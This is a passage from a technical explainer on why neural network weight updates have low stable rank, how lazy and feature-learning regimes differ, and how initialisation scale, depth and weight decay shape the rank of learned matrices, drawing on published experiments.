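For realistic training sets, though, the bound does not restrict the rank. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while a layer of width 1,000 already cannot have rank above 1,000. If the update is low-rank in any useful sense, it must be low in stable rank.

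### Why the update has a low stable rank

Outer products with similar factors add up mostly along the same direction. For instance, if two examples have activations (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), perpendicular unit backward signals, and coefficients of 1, then the rows of ΔW are the two activation vectors, up to a rotation. The singular values of ΔW are 1.41 and 0.28. Its rank is therefore 2, but its stable rank is only 1.04 because the activations share their first coordinate.

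Real activations share a direction too, for a rather mundane reason. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the activation vectors of different examples all lean towards a common mean. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, turn this into a bound. Over many examples, the stable rank of the activation matrix is at most about

(average squared length of h) / (squared length of the average h)

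If the input to each ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², the neuron's average output is s/√(2π) and its average squared output is s²/2, which is π times the square of the average output. The stable rank of the activations is therefore at most about 3, however many neurons the layer has. For Gaussian data, this holds in the first hidden layer for any weights, but the corresponding theorem for deeper layers assumes random weights.

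The argument fails for activations that average to zero. SwiGLU, a gated activation common in language models, multiplies two differently weighted versions of its input, and at random initialisation the products average to nearly zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy find that the stable rank then grows with the width.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein measured the update itself in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023). They computed a single gradient step on batches of CIFAR-10 images for randomly initialised networks with two hidden layers of width 300. Even for large batches, the update to the second weight matrix had a stable rank below 10, out of a possible 300, and the results looked similar after training. The stacked activations and the stacked backward signals also had low stable rank. Half of these networks used tanh, which is symmetric about zero, so the common-mean argument does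 not cover them. In those networks, the low stable rank probably comes from the images, whose pixels are strongly correlated.

For two-layer networks, Sonthalia and colleagues show where the gradient's few directions come from. Let aⱼ be the output weight of neuron j, wⱼ its input weights, and γ the factor in front of the network's sum, 1/√m or 1/m. The gradient of the loss for wⱼ is

(γaⱼ/n) Σᵢ rᵢ φ′(wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ

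where rᵢ is the error on example i. Now replace the slope φ′ by its average for that neuron. What is left is a number that depends on the neuron times the vector Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, which is the same for all neurons. Every row of the gradient then points the same way, and the matrix has rank one.

The slopes' deviations from their averages add a diffuse remainder and, if the inputs have one dominant direction, a second rank-one term along it. How much this second term matters depends on the standard deviation of the data along that direction, written here as n^ν. With smooth activation functions, the gradient is close to rank one for ν below 1/4 and can be close to rank two for ν between 1/4 and 1/2. Above 1/2 it is again close to rank one, but along the dominant data direction. The factor γ multiplies all the terms equally, so a single gradient can look much the same under NTK and mean-field scaling.

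These theorems assume fewer training examples than input coordinates, along with conditions on the weights and the errors. They don't cover CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Sonthalia and colleagues nevertheless saw the predicted dominant directions in gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on features that a pretrained network had extracted from CIFAR-10.

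Calling a gradient "low-rank" can still mislead, because stable rank barely reflects a long tail of small singular values. Davis and Drusvyatskiy account for this tail with the *nuclear rank*, which is the squared nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values, squared) divided by the squared Frobenius norm. The matrix from earlier with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1 has stable rank 2 and nuclear rank 60.5. In a small GPT-type language model, they found that the activations kept a low stable rank throughout training while the gradients kept a large nuclear rank. For the matrix that converts words into vectors, the gradient's nuclear rank rose from roughly 100 to 400.

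I expect the complete update to have a somewhat higher stable rank than the single steps that Yang and colleagues measured, for two reasons. First, when a network is trained to zero error, much of its movement goes into fitting the weak eigenvectors of Θ, which the first gradient barely affects. Second, the leading direction of the gradient can change during training. Sonthalia and colleagues saw it change considerably under NTK scaling but stay nearly constant under mean-field scaling. Their steps were large and they normalised the weights, so this was not strictly lazy training.

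### How large the update is

A low-rank update can still transform a weight matrix if it is large enough. In a layer between two hidden layers of width m, the initial weights have size about 1/√m once the factor 1/√m from the NTK set-up is folded into them. The activation vector h has entries of order one, so its length is about √m. The output weights are also of size 1/√m, so g has length of order one.

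Suppose that training adds the update c·ghᵀ to this layer. The output then changes by

gᵀ(c·ghᵀ)h = c‖g‖²‖h‖²

which is of order cm. Fitting the targets requires a change of order one, so c must be about 1/m. The update's spectral norm is c‖g‖‖h‖, or about 1/√m.

Feature learning needs smaller output weights. If they have size 1/m, then g has length 1/√m, c has to be of order one, and the update's spectral norm stays of order one at every width. Yang and colleagues show that the hidden activations keep changing because an update of this size changes h by an amount comparable to h itself. The first two rows below give their scaling rules for a square layer, with constants left out. The last row follows from shrinking the update by √m.

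| Matrix | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | m | 1 | √m | 1/√m |
| Update, feature-learning scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/m |
| Update, NTK scaling | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m^(3/2) |

The common claim that the weights of very wide networks do not move holds under both scalings in the Frobenius norm, but only under NTK scaling in the spectral norm. Even the feature-learning update is smaller than the initial matrix by a factor of √m in the Frobenius norm. The initial matrix spreads its size over m directions while the update concentrates on a few, so the update can be large in those directions even when its Frobenius norm is relatively small.

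Yang and colleagues checked the rates in 2023 by training networks of width m, from 16 to 4,096, on 200 CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars. The relative change in the second weight matrix, measured by spectral norm, fell like 1/√m under NTK scaling and stayed roughly constant under feature-learning scaling.

At width 1,000, the singular values of the initial matrix fill the range from 0 to 2, and their squares sum to about 1,000, so the stable rank is 1,000/4 = 250. With constants set to one, the update has a spectral norm of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Adding the update can shift each singular value by at most this norm, so the largest one ends up between 1.97 and 2.03. Even if the update has stable rank 10, the stable rank of the final matrix is between about 240 and 260.

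The ordinary rank hardly changes either. About 980 of the 1,000 initial singular values exceed 0.032, and an update of that size cannot reduce any of them to zero, whatever the update's rank.

### The threshold for a visible spike

One might still hope to find the update by looking for a singular value that stands apart from the rest. Random matrix theory rules this out when the update is small. Let W₀ be the initial square matrix, and add θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors chosen independently of W₀. For a large matrix, a singular value s can sit outside the initial range only if

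θ · φ̄(s) = 1,  where φ̄(s) is the average of s/(s² − σ²)

over all singular values σ of W₀. The average falls as s moves away from the initial range, and it is largest at the edge, s = 2, where it equals 1. If θ is below 1 the equation has no solution, and no spike appears. Above 1, the spike sits at θ + 1/θ.

When θ = 2, for instance, the largest singular value is 2.5, and its left singular vector has a squared overlap of 75% with u. When θ = 0.9, the largest singular value stays at 2 and its left singular vector has essentially no overlap with u, although the added matrix's spectral norm is almost half that of W₀. This sudden change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

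The update of 0.03 is about thirty times too small to cross the threshold. It is also not independent of W₀, because the backward signals depend on which neurons W₀ activates, but it still cannot shift any singular value by more than 0.03. As width grows, the threshold stays fixed and the NTK update shrinks, so wider networks fall further below it. Under feature-learning scaling, the update has a spectral norm of order one and can cross the threshold.

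For a fixed training set and growing width, the kernel account predicts that weight updates have low stable rank but the final weight matrices are full-rank. Only a process that removes the initial weights, such as weight decay, could give the final matrices low stable rank too.

### Weight spectra after training

The prediction is less clear-cut when the training set grows along with the network. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) let the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow in proportion, and train the first layer of a two-layer network by gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. If the network is wide enough relative to the input dimension and the learning rate is not too large, training fits the data exactly, and the overall distribution of the first layer's singular values converges to the one at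 initialisation. The same holds for the eigenvalues of the NTK and of the Gram matrix of the hidden features.

The proof bounds the size of the update. After rescaling so that the initial singular values stay in a fixed range, the update's Frobenius norm is at most a constant R, however large the network is. So the squared shifts of all the singular values add up to at most R². If R is 2, at most four singular values can move by 1 or more, too few to visibly change a histogram of thousands.

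Wang and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only the bulk of the singular values and allows for outliers. The theorem also does not establish that the network stays in the kernel regime.

In experiments from 2022, they trained one architecture, with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, on 2,000 noisy examples whose targets depended mainly on a single direction of the input. They varied only the optimiser and the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight separately. The benchmark in the last row is the exact solution of the linearised model.

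| Training | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22.0 | bulk and one spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearised model | – | – | 0.319 |

The final weights matched the kernel prediction in the runs where the spectra stayed the same. Both runs that beat the linearised model had changed spectra. With the large learning rate, the leading singular vector of the first layer lined up with the direction that determined the targets. The spike appeared only above a certain learning rate, roughly as the random-matrix threshold suggests. In related models, a single large enough gradient step produces the spike. With Adam, many singular values left the bulk, which is what "heavy tail" refers to.

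Wang and colleagues assign the first two runs to the lazy regime. Yet these runs have errors about 15% higher than the linearised model's, so an unchanged spectrum does not mean that the network has learned the kernel solution. A changed spectrum does not guarantee accurate predictions either, since one of their networks had heavy-tailed weights but predicted worse than a constant guess. In the other runs, predictions improved because the directions outside the bulk matched the targets.

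The same pattern appeared in a small convolutional network that distinguished two classes of CIFAR-10 images, although this comparison used the spectra of the NTK rather than those of the weights. Gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged and reached 79% accuracy. SGD gave it a heavier tail and reached 84%. Adam changed it most and reached 86.4%.

### Information that the spectrum hides

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether a weight matrix has learned nothing if its spectrum still looks random after lazy training. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, controlled laziness with the output factor α of Chizat and colleagues, and examined the matrix of the second hidden layer.

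| Regime | α | Singular values of the trained matrix | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | random bulk, many large values outside it | 52.7% |
| Typical | 1 | random bulk, some large values outside it | 55.2% |
| Lazy | 5 | almost the initial distribution | 50.4% |

The singular vectors of the lazy network also looked random. Thamm and colleagues tested whether each vector's entries could have come from a Gaussian distribution, as they would in a random matrix, and found no evidence against it. In the typical network, the vectors with the largest singular values failed this test.

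Thamm and colleagues then reset the second hidden layer of the lazy network to its initial weights and left the other layers as trained. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. The update to that layer therefore contributed about eight percentage points, even though it was not visible in the spectrum of the trained matrix. The remaining 42.3%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, must come from the other layers. Those layers were not all equally lazy, since the first tended towards the rich regime in the paper's layer-by-layer comparison with linearised networks.

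Subtracting the initial matrix made the update visible. The difference, ΔW, had its own random-looking bulk, plus a few large singular values whose vectors were clearly not random. So the kernel account is right that what the layer learned lies mostly in a few directions of the update, but "low-rank update" is a simplification because ΔW also contains many small components. Balzano and colleagues reproduce weight changes measured in 2024 that show a similar pattern.

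This also limits what anyone can infer from a trained matrix alone. For example, truncating a lazily trained W to its largest singular values would mostly keep directions of the random initial matrix. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network with random weights generates the targets. A second network that has learned to copy it perfectly has weights that look entirely random.

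### Full-rank weights, few input directions

A network with a full-rank first layer can still respond to only a few input directions, and a low-rank update is one way to get there. In a two-layer ReLU network with output weights aⱼ = ±1, suppose that training moves the input weights of neuron j by c·aⱼv, with the same vector v for every neuron. This is the rank-one pattern from the gradient formula. To first order, and leaving out the factor γ, the output changes by

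Σⱼ aⱼ φ′(wⱼ · x) (c·aⱼv · x) = c (v · x) × (number of active neurons)

For any input x, about half of the randomly initialised neurons are active, so the learned change is close to a constant times v · x. It therefore depends almost entirely on one direction, even though the first-layer matrix has full rank. The other directions have a small effect because the number of active neurons depends slightly on every coordinate of x.

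In 2023 experiments, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found this combination on image data. They used a frozen, pretrained network to turn each image into 2,048 features and trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on top. With initial weights scaled for the lazy regime, the effective rank of the first-layer matrix stayed high throughout training. (Their version of effective rank applies the entropy formula to the squared singular values, which gives small ones less weight than Roy and Vetterli's does.)

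They then searched for a small subspace of the 2,048-dimensional feature space that determined the trained network's predictions. To test a subspace, they combined the features of two images, taking the component inside the subspace from image A and the rest from image B. If the network uses only the subspace, it should give the combined features A's label.

| Data set | Directions in the subspace | Accuracy on ordinary images | Mixed images: label of A | Mixed images: label of B |
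|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Waterbirds | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 2 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 49.8% |

Between 1 and 15 directions out of 2,048 largely determined the label. Agreement with B was at about chance level, including on Waterbirds, where one class is much larger than the other. The result is weakest on ten-class Imagenette, where replacing the other 2,033 directions caused a drop of nearly 12 percentage points.

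The numerical outputs were less confined than the labels. Swapping in the rest of image B changed them by 25% to 56% of their size, depending on the data set. Part of that change may come from the random initial function, which responds to every direction. Morwani and colleagues also identified the lazy regime by the scale of the initial weights, and a network with only 100 hidden neurons may well have partly left that regime.

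A version of the result provably holds for the infinite-width kernel on an artificial data set. The first coordinate of each input is γ for one class and −γ for the other. Each of the other coordinates is 0 for the negative class and randomly 1 or −1 for the positive class, so any one of them also separates the classes, but only with a nonlinear rule. If the input has enough coordinates and γ lies in a suitable range, the maximum-margin kernel classifier predicts the label from the first coordinate alone.

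In the rich regime, where the output scale was smaller, the effective rank of the same 100-neuron networks' first-layer matrix instead dropped sharply towards the end of training. The matrix's leading singular vectors spanned the subspace that determined the predictions, which had 1, 10, 3 and 1 dimensions on the four data sets.

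## Initialisation scale and the passage from minimum norm to low rank

Morwani and colleagues trained networks on the same data with gradient descent, and the first layer ended up high-rank or low-rank depending on the initialisation scale. The difference must therefore come from the path gradient descent took. A problem with one unknown number is enough to show how the initialisation scale can determine the rank.

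### One missing entry

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. For example, the symmetric matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, x) is missing x, and any value of x agrees with the known entries. The determinant is 2x − 1, so the matrix has rank 1 if x = 0.5 and rank 2 otherwise.

To learn x, write the matrix as M = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 2 × 2 weight matrices that both start at α times the identity matrix I. M then starts at zero whatever α is. Let R be the matrix of errors on the known entries, with a zero in the unknown position. Under half the squared error and infinitesimal steps, the weights obey dU/dt = −2RU and dV/dt = 2RV, so

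dM/dt = −2(RS + SR),  with S = UUᵀ + VVᵀ

Gradient descent also keeps the product of UUᵀ and VVᵀ equal to α⁴I, which ties S to M:

S² = M² + 4α⁴I

If α is large, 4α⁴I is much larger than M², and S stays close to 2α²I throughout training. In the limit, which is the kernel regime, the equation for M becomes dM/dt = −8α²R, and x stays at its starting value of 0 because R is zero in the unknown position. At large but finite α, x moves slightly, to about 1/(12α⁴), which is 0.005 for α = 2.

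If α is tiny, S is tiny too, and M can move quickly only along directions in which it has already grown. At the start, −R has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 2.41 and −0.41. U grows exponentially along the first eigenvector, while V grows along the second at about a sixth of the rate. By the time UUᵀ is large enough to affect the error, it is almost a rank-one matrix uuᵀ, and V is still negligible. A rank-one matrix uuᵀ fits the known entries only if u₁² = 2 and u₁u₂ = 1, so the missing entry u₂² must be 0.5. As UUᵀ approaches this matrix, the error vanishes and V stops growing. The missing entry falls short of 0.5 by an amount of order α^1.66.

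| Start | x | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large α | 0 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Tiny α | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The kernel solution necessarily has the smaller Frobenius norm, because the squared norm is 6 + x², but it has a larger nuclear norm and a higher rank. The difference in rank would be easy to miss using stable rank, which is only 1.03 for the kernel solution, whereas its effective rank is 1.52.

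M is the matrix that the model represents, not a weight matrix, but in this example the weight matrices U and V show the same pattern. When α is tiny, U ends close to rank one and V close to zero, because the initial αI contributes very little to either. When α is large, both stay near αI and keep full rank.

### Between the two limits

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a diagonal version of this model for every α. The prediction is an ordinary linear function of the input with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and all the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at α. If gradient descent with infinitesimal steps fits the data, it does so with the coefficients that minimise

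Q(β) = α² Σ g(βᵢ/α²),  where g(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, g(z) is about z²/4, so for large α the quantity to minimise is the sum of squared coefficients. Far from zero, g(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks, Q becomes proportional to the sum of absolute values, the ℓ₁ norm. Minimising this norm tends to set many coefficients to zero. If we put the coefficients on the diagonal of a matrix, the sum of squares is its squared Frobenius norm, the ℓ₁ norm is its nuclear norm, and the number of non-zero coefficients is its rank.

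The linearised model with two weights and one example had to satisfy 2a + b = 5 and reached (2, 1), the shortest solution. If a and b are instead coefficients of the squared form, the answer depends on α:

| α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.016 |

As α falls, the solution approaches (2.5, 0), which has the smallest ℓ₁ norm and which the linearised model could never reach.

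How small α has to be depends on how much larger one coefficient in the condition is than the other. If the condition is 2a + 1.9b = 5, then b shrinks only like α^0.1, and reducing it to a tenth of a's value takes an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a polynomially large α is enough to approximate the kernel solution, whereas some problems need an exponentially small α to approximate the ℓ₁ solution. Adding a third layer, so that the coefficients are uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, leaves both limits unchanged, but a polynomially small α is then enough to approximate the ℓ₁ solution.

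In this model, gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to the initial weights only in the limits of large and small α. Between these limits, the nearest fit differs from the one gradient descent reaches, and it approaches the ℓ₁ solution much sooner as α shrinks. The minimum-norm principle therefore fails even as a statement about weights once the network leaves the kernel regime. The relative sizes of the initial weights affect the kernel solution but not the ℓ₁ one.

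The choice of limit can determine whether the model generalises. If only r of the d coefficients in the true rule are non-zero, the ℓ₁ solution needs on the order of r log d examples to recover the rule, while the kernel solution needs on the order of d.

Width affects training through the same quantity S. Let M = UVᵀ, where U and V have d rows and k columns and every weight is random with standard deviation α. The entries of M start at about α²√k, because the random products mostly cancel. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ are sums of squares, which do not cancel, so they start at α²k. These larger matrices control how M changes during training. In a 2020 experiment, Woodworth and colleagues trained the model on 60 entries of a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix and found that its behaviour changed at α²k ≈ 1. Well below that value, the solution had nearly the same nuclear norm as the true matrix,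 while well above it the unobserved entries stayed at their initial values. With k = 10,000, α would have to be well below 0.01 to leave the kernel regime, so widening a model without shrinking its initial weights pushes it towards the higher-rank solution.

### Nuclear norm or rank

In the 2 × 2 example the smallest nuclear norm and the smallest rank go together, so it cannot show which of them gradient descent minimises. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent on a full-size factor U, with M = UUᵀ, converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and the start is close enough to zero. Gradient descent on the entries of M, starting from zero, gives the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm, so the tendency toward low rank must come from the factorisation and not from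 gradient descent alone.

They proved the conjecture for measurements that commute. Each measurement is the inner product of M with a fixed matrix, and the measurements commute if multiplying any two of these matrices gives the same result in either order. Matrix completion does not satisfy this condition, since the matrices that pick out the entries (1, 1) and (1, 2) do not commute. The 2 × 2 example agrees with the conjecture, but the theorem does not cover it.

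Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, put the conjecture in doubt by looking at products of N matrices. If the factors start out balanced, which small initial weights approximately guarantee, each singular value σ of the product obeys

dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) × (component of the gradient along the singular vectors of σ)

With N = 1 the power of σ disappears, so all singular values respond equally to the same gradient. With N = 2 a singular value of 1 changes ten times as fast as one of 0.1 under the same gradient, and with N = 3 about 22 times as fast. Large singular values therefore fit the data before the small ones have grown much.

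In their 2019 experiments, gradient descent filled in the missing entries of random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, the true matrix was the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and gradient descent recovered it with every factorisation. With fewer entries, it reached solutions with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the effect was stronger with three factors than with two. Earlier evidence that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm came largely from problems with enough data for the minimum-nuclear-norm and lowest-rank solutions to coincide.

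The same paper proves that for commuting measurements, the solution reached in the limit of infinitely small initialisation has the smallest nuclear norm at any depth. This is in tension with the claim that depth strengthens the preference for low rank. The diagonal model suggests one way to reconcile them. Depth may have less effect on the limit itself than on how small the initial weights must be to get close to it. In the experiments, shrinking the initial weights further changed the result for two factors but not for three, as this explanation would predict.

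Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the route more exactly. Under some technical assumptions, gradient descent on UUᵀ from an infinitesimal start follows a greedy procedure:

1. Fit the data as well as possible with a matrix of rank one.
2. If an error remains, add a tiny component along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient.
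3. Fit again with rank two, and continue until the matrix fits the data.

The simplest case is a target matrix with every entry visible. If M starts at α times the identity, a target eigenvalue μ appears suddenly in M at about time log(1/α)/(2μ). For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the times are 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9. The learned matrix is close to rank one between times 1.7 and 3.5, and close to rank two between 3.5 and 6.9. A smaller α lengthens these plateaus and makes the steps between them sharper.

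The greedy description also leads to a counterexample to the conjecture. Li, Luo and Lyu construct a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix in which entries (1, 4) and (2, 3) are 100, entry (1, 3) is 1, and all other entries except their mirror images are missing. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. A rank-one completion also exists, but its nuclear norm is 20,002 because it needs entries as large as 10,000. Gradient descent from an infinitesimal start reaches the rank-one completion.

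No other norm can replace the nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen (2020) show why in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using another 2 × 2 matrix, and Razin's later thesis recounts the result. The bottom right entry is 0, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the top left entry, w, is missing. Every exact completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. But as w grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks, so the effective rank falls from 2 towards 1.

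Suppose the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant, which happens with probability one half under common random initialisations. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps cannot change the sign of the determinant, so the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the loss falls, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so w must grow without limit. At a loss of 0.0001, w is at least about 70. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, and its effective rank goes to 1.

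This problem is contrived, and the theorem requires the determinant to be positive, but the effect does not depend on the bottom right entry being exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, setting w = 100 gives a rank-one completion, and Razin and Cohen prove that the solution must then have a norm of roughly that order, far above the minimum. The greedy description explains both counterexamples better than any norm does, although a greedy search is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible rank.

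### Nonlinear networks

All the models so far are linear in their inputs. Starting scale has a similar effect on nonlinear networks, but the evidence comes mostly from measurements of the kernel and the test error rather than of rank. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the kernel's relative change in the lazy regime falls as 1/(α√m), where m is the width and α multiplies the output. The crossover to feature learning occurs where the kernel's change is about as large as the initial kernel.

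In 2020, Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on the MNIST digits, multiplying the standard initial weights by a factor α. Every run fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. The higher error was only slightly better than the 2.7% from training just the output layer on top of random hidden weights. The standard initialisation, α = 1, lay just outside the kernel regime. Measurements by Nikolaou and colleagues in 2026 on much larger models are consistent with this, since feature learning helped those models fit more of the weak directions.

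These results leave open which object becomes low-rank. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) identify the weight update as one such object by analysing a single gradient step. Their network has one hidden layer, the inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers of hidden neurons, training examples and input coordinates grow in proportion. In this setting, a wide class of fixed kernels, including the initial NTK, can learn no more than the linear part of the target function.

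The first gradient for the hidden layer is close to rank one, and its direction in input space follows the linear part of the target. Ba and colleagues take one gradient step on this layer, then fit the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The result depends on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Size of the update | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
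| Of order 1 | Spectral norm comparable to that of the initial weights | Better than with random hidden weights, but no better than the best linear model |
| Of order √N | Spectral norm comparable to the Frobenius norm of the initial weights | For some targets, better than the fixed kernels can achieve |

The smaller step can already push a singular value out of the random bulk, but it changes each neuron's input too little to use the neuron's nonlinear response. A visible spike is therefore weaker evidence of useful features than it looks. A fresh Gaussian input has only an order-one component along the spike, and the update spreads this over N neurons, so each neuron's input changes by about 1/√N. Multiplying the learning rate by √N makes this change order one.

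The larger step also lowers the stable rank of the final matrix, although the matrix still has full rank. With constants set to one, the initial weights and the update each have squared Frobenius norm N, and the update has only one nonzero singular value. The stable rank of their sum is therefore about 2N/N = 2. After the smaller step, it remains of order N. The scaling rules for wide layers described earlier imply that the update is even smaller relative to the initial weights in the kernel regime.

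### How the kernel turns towards the labels

The Jacobian also changes during feature learning. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) found that the gradients of the output line up along a few directions relevant to the task, which they interpret as feature selection combined with compression. Oymak and colleagues saw the same change in the Jacobian of the ResNet they trained.

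A linear network with one hidden neuron shows how a tiny start produces this alignment. Let f(x) = a(w · x), where a is a number and w a vector. The gradient with respect to a is w · x, and the gradient with respect to w is ax, so the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′)

While the output is negligible, the errors are just the labels, and the weights obey da/dt = w · b and dw/dt = ab, where b is the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. The solution that takes over has w pointing along b and a equal in size to the length of w. Both grow exponentially, while the components of w perpendicular to b stay where they were. If the weights start near 0.001 and grow a hundredfold, w points almost entirely along b, yet the output is still only about 0.01 for an input of length one. The loss has barely moved, but the kernel has already taken the shape

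s[(x · x′) + (v · x)(v · x′)]

where v is the unit vector along b and s is the common value of a² and the squared length of w. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, v then stays fixed and only s grows.

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) calls this sequence silent alignment. Early in training the kernel acquires a low-rank part, here the rank-one term in v, and then mainly grows in scale. The final network is close to the solution of kernel regression with the learned kernel rather than the initial one. Correlated inputs weaken the effect. In a deep linear network with L layers, the rank-one term is multiplied by L − 1, so its share of the kernel increases with depth.

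Kernel theory can thus describe a feature-learning network quite well once the kernel has settled. But it cannot predict which kernel training will produce, and the initial kernel's eigenvalues, which it uses to predict the learned function, are no longer the relevant ones.

The learned term leaves the (x · x′) term in place, so alignment alone does not make the whole kernel low-rank. It also does not determine the rank of a weight matrix. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) give the closest nonlinear counterpart of the 2 × 2 example for weights in *Geometric Compression of Invariant Manifolds in Neural Nets*. They studied data whose labels depend on only a few input directions. A network with one hidden layer and infinitesimal initial weights becomes nearly insensitive to the other directions, shrinking them relative to the informative ones by a factor of about √n for n training examples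 (about 100 for 10,000 examples). With large initial weights, the lazy case, no compression occurs.

Here the function's dependence on its input and the first weight matrix become low-rank together. This is again largely because the initialisation is tiny, which leaves the network little random weight to remove along the irrelevant directions.

The effective rank of the initial weights matters as well as their scale. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023) varied this rank in *How Connectivity Structure Shapes Rich and Lazy Learning in Neural Circuits* and found that high-rank initial weights usually make training lazier. Low-rank initial weights usually lead to larger changes in the network, unless their few directions already suit the task, so that little has to change. The usual random initialisation has full rank, so by this measure it favours lazy training even before its scale is considered.

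### Do features move in the lazy regime?

The contrast between the two regimes rests on the claim that a lazy network learns no features. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats this claim, but St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute it in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They accept that individual neurons stop moving as the width grows, but they define an input's features as the whole vector of activations in the last hidden layer. They then ask how far that vector moves and how the inner products between different inputs' vectors change.

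By this definition, features do move. If each of m neurons changes by about 1/√m, the squared changes sum to order one, so the vector moves about the same distance however wide the layer is. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner products between the hidden vectors of different inputs change during training, even in the infinite-width limit. They fairly criticise a well-known demonstration that lazy networks learn useless word representations. It used a single hidden layer with no nonlinearity and gave every word an input perpendicular to all the others, so the hidden vectors of different words start out unrelated and stay so. Adding a second hidden layer with ReLU is enough to break this independence.

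The disagreement is partly about what to compare the movement with. In the NTK scaling, the activation vector has length of order √m, so a movement of fixed length shrinks to zero as a fraction of it as m grows, and the kernel can stay fixed. A proof that an inner product is not constant therefore does not rule out a relative change that goes to zero.

The experiment supports the dissent less than it first appears to. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a subset of text8, a standard text collection, and measured absolute changes in the last hidden layer:

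| Width | Distance moved by the whole layer | Largest change in one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.90 | 0.096 |
| 30,000 | 10.56 | 0.138 |

In the kernel limit, the distance in the middle column should level off and the largest change in one neuron should fall as the layer gets wider, but both increased. The networks may not have been close to the limit, in which case the movement of their features is weak evidence about lazy training.

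Even if we accept the broader definition of a feature, it does not give low-rank weights. The proof itself uses the fact that the weights converge to their initial values as the width grows. What it does imply is a low-rank change in the features. With one output, training moves the last hidden layer, before its nonlinear function, by

(a number that depends on the input) × (the vector of initial output weights)/√m

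The vector is the same for every input. If we stack the feature changes with one row per training example, the matrix has rank one, or, for a network with several outputs, rank at most the number of outputs. Training adds this small matrix to a much larger matrix of initial features.

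## Depth, weight decay and gradient noise as sources of low-rank weights

In the kernel regime, the random initial weights stay almost unchanged, and they are the only reason the final weight matrices have full rank. Training usually includes weight decay, which the fixed-kernel derivation omits and which, given enough steps, removes the initial weights' contribution. Depth and small batches can lower the rank further, though mostly in combination with weight decay.

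### How weight decay erases the initial weights

In plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. If G is the gradient of the original loss, infinitesimal steps give

dW/dt = −G − λW

and the weights at time t are

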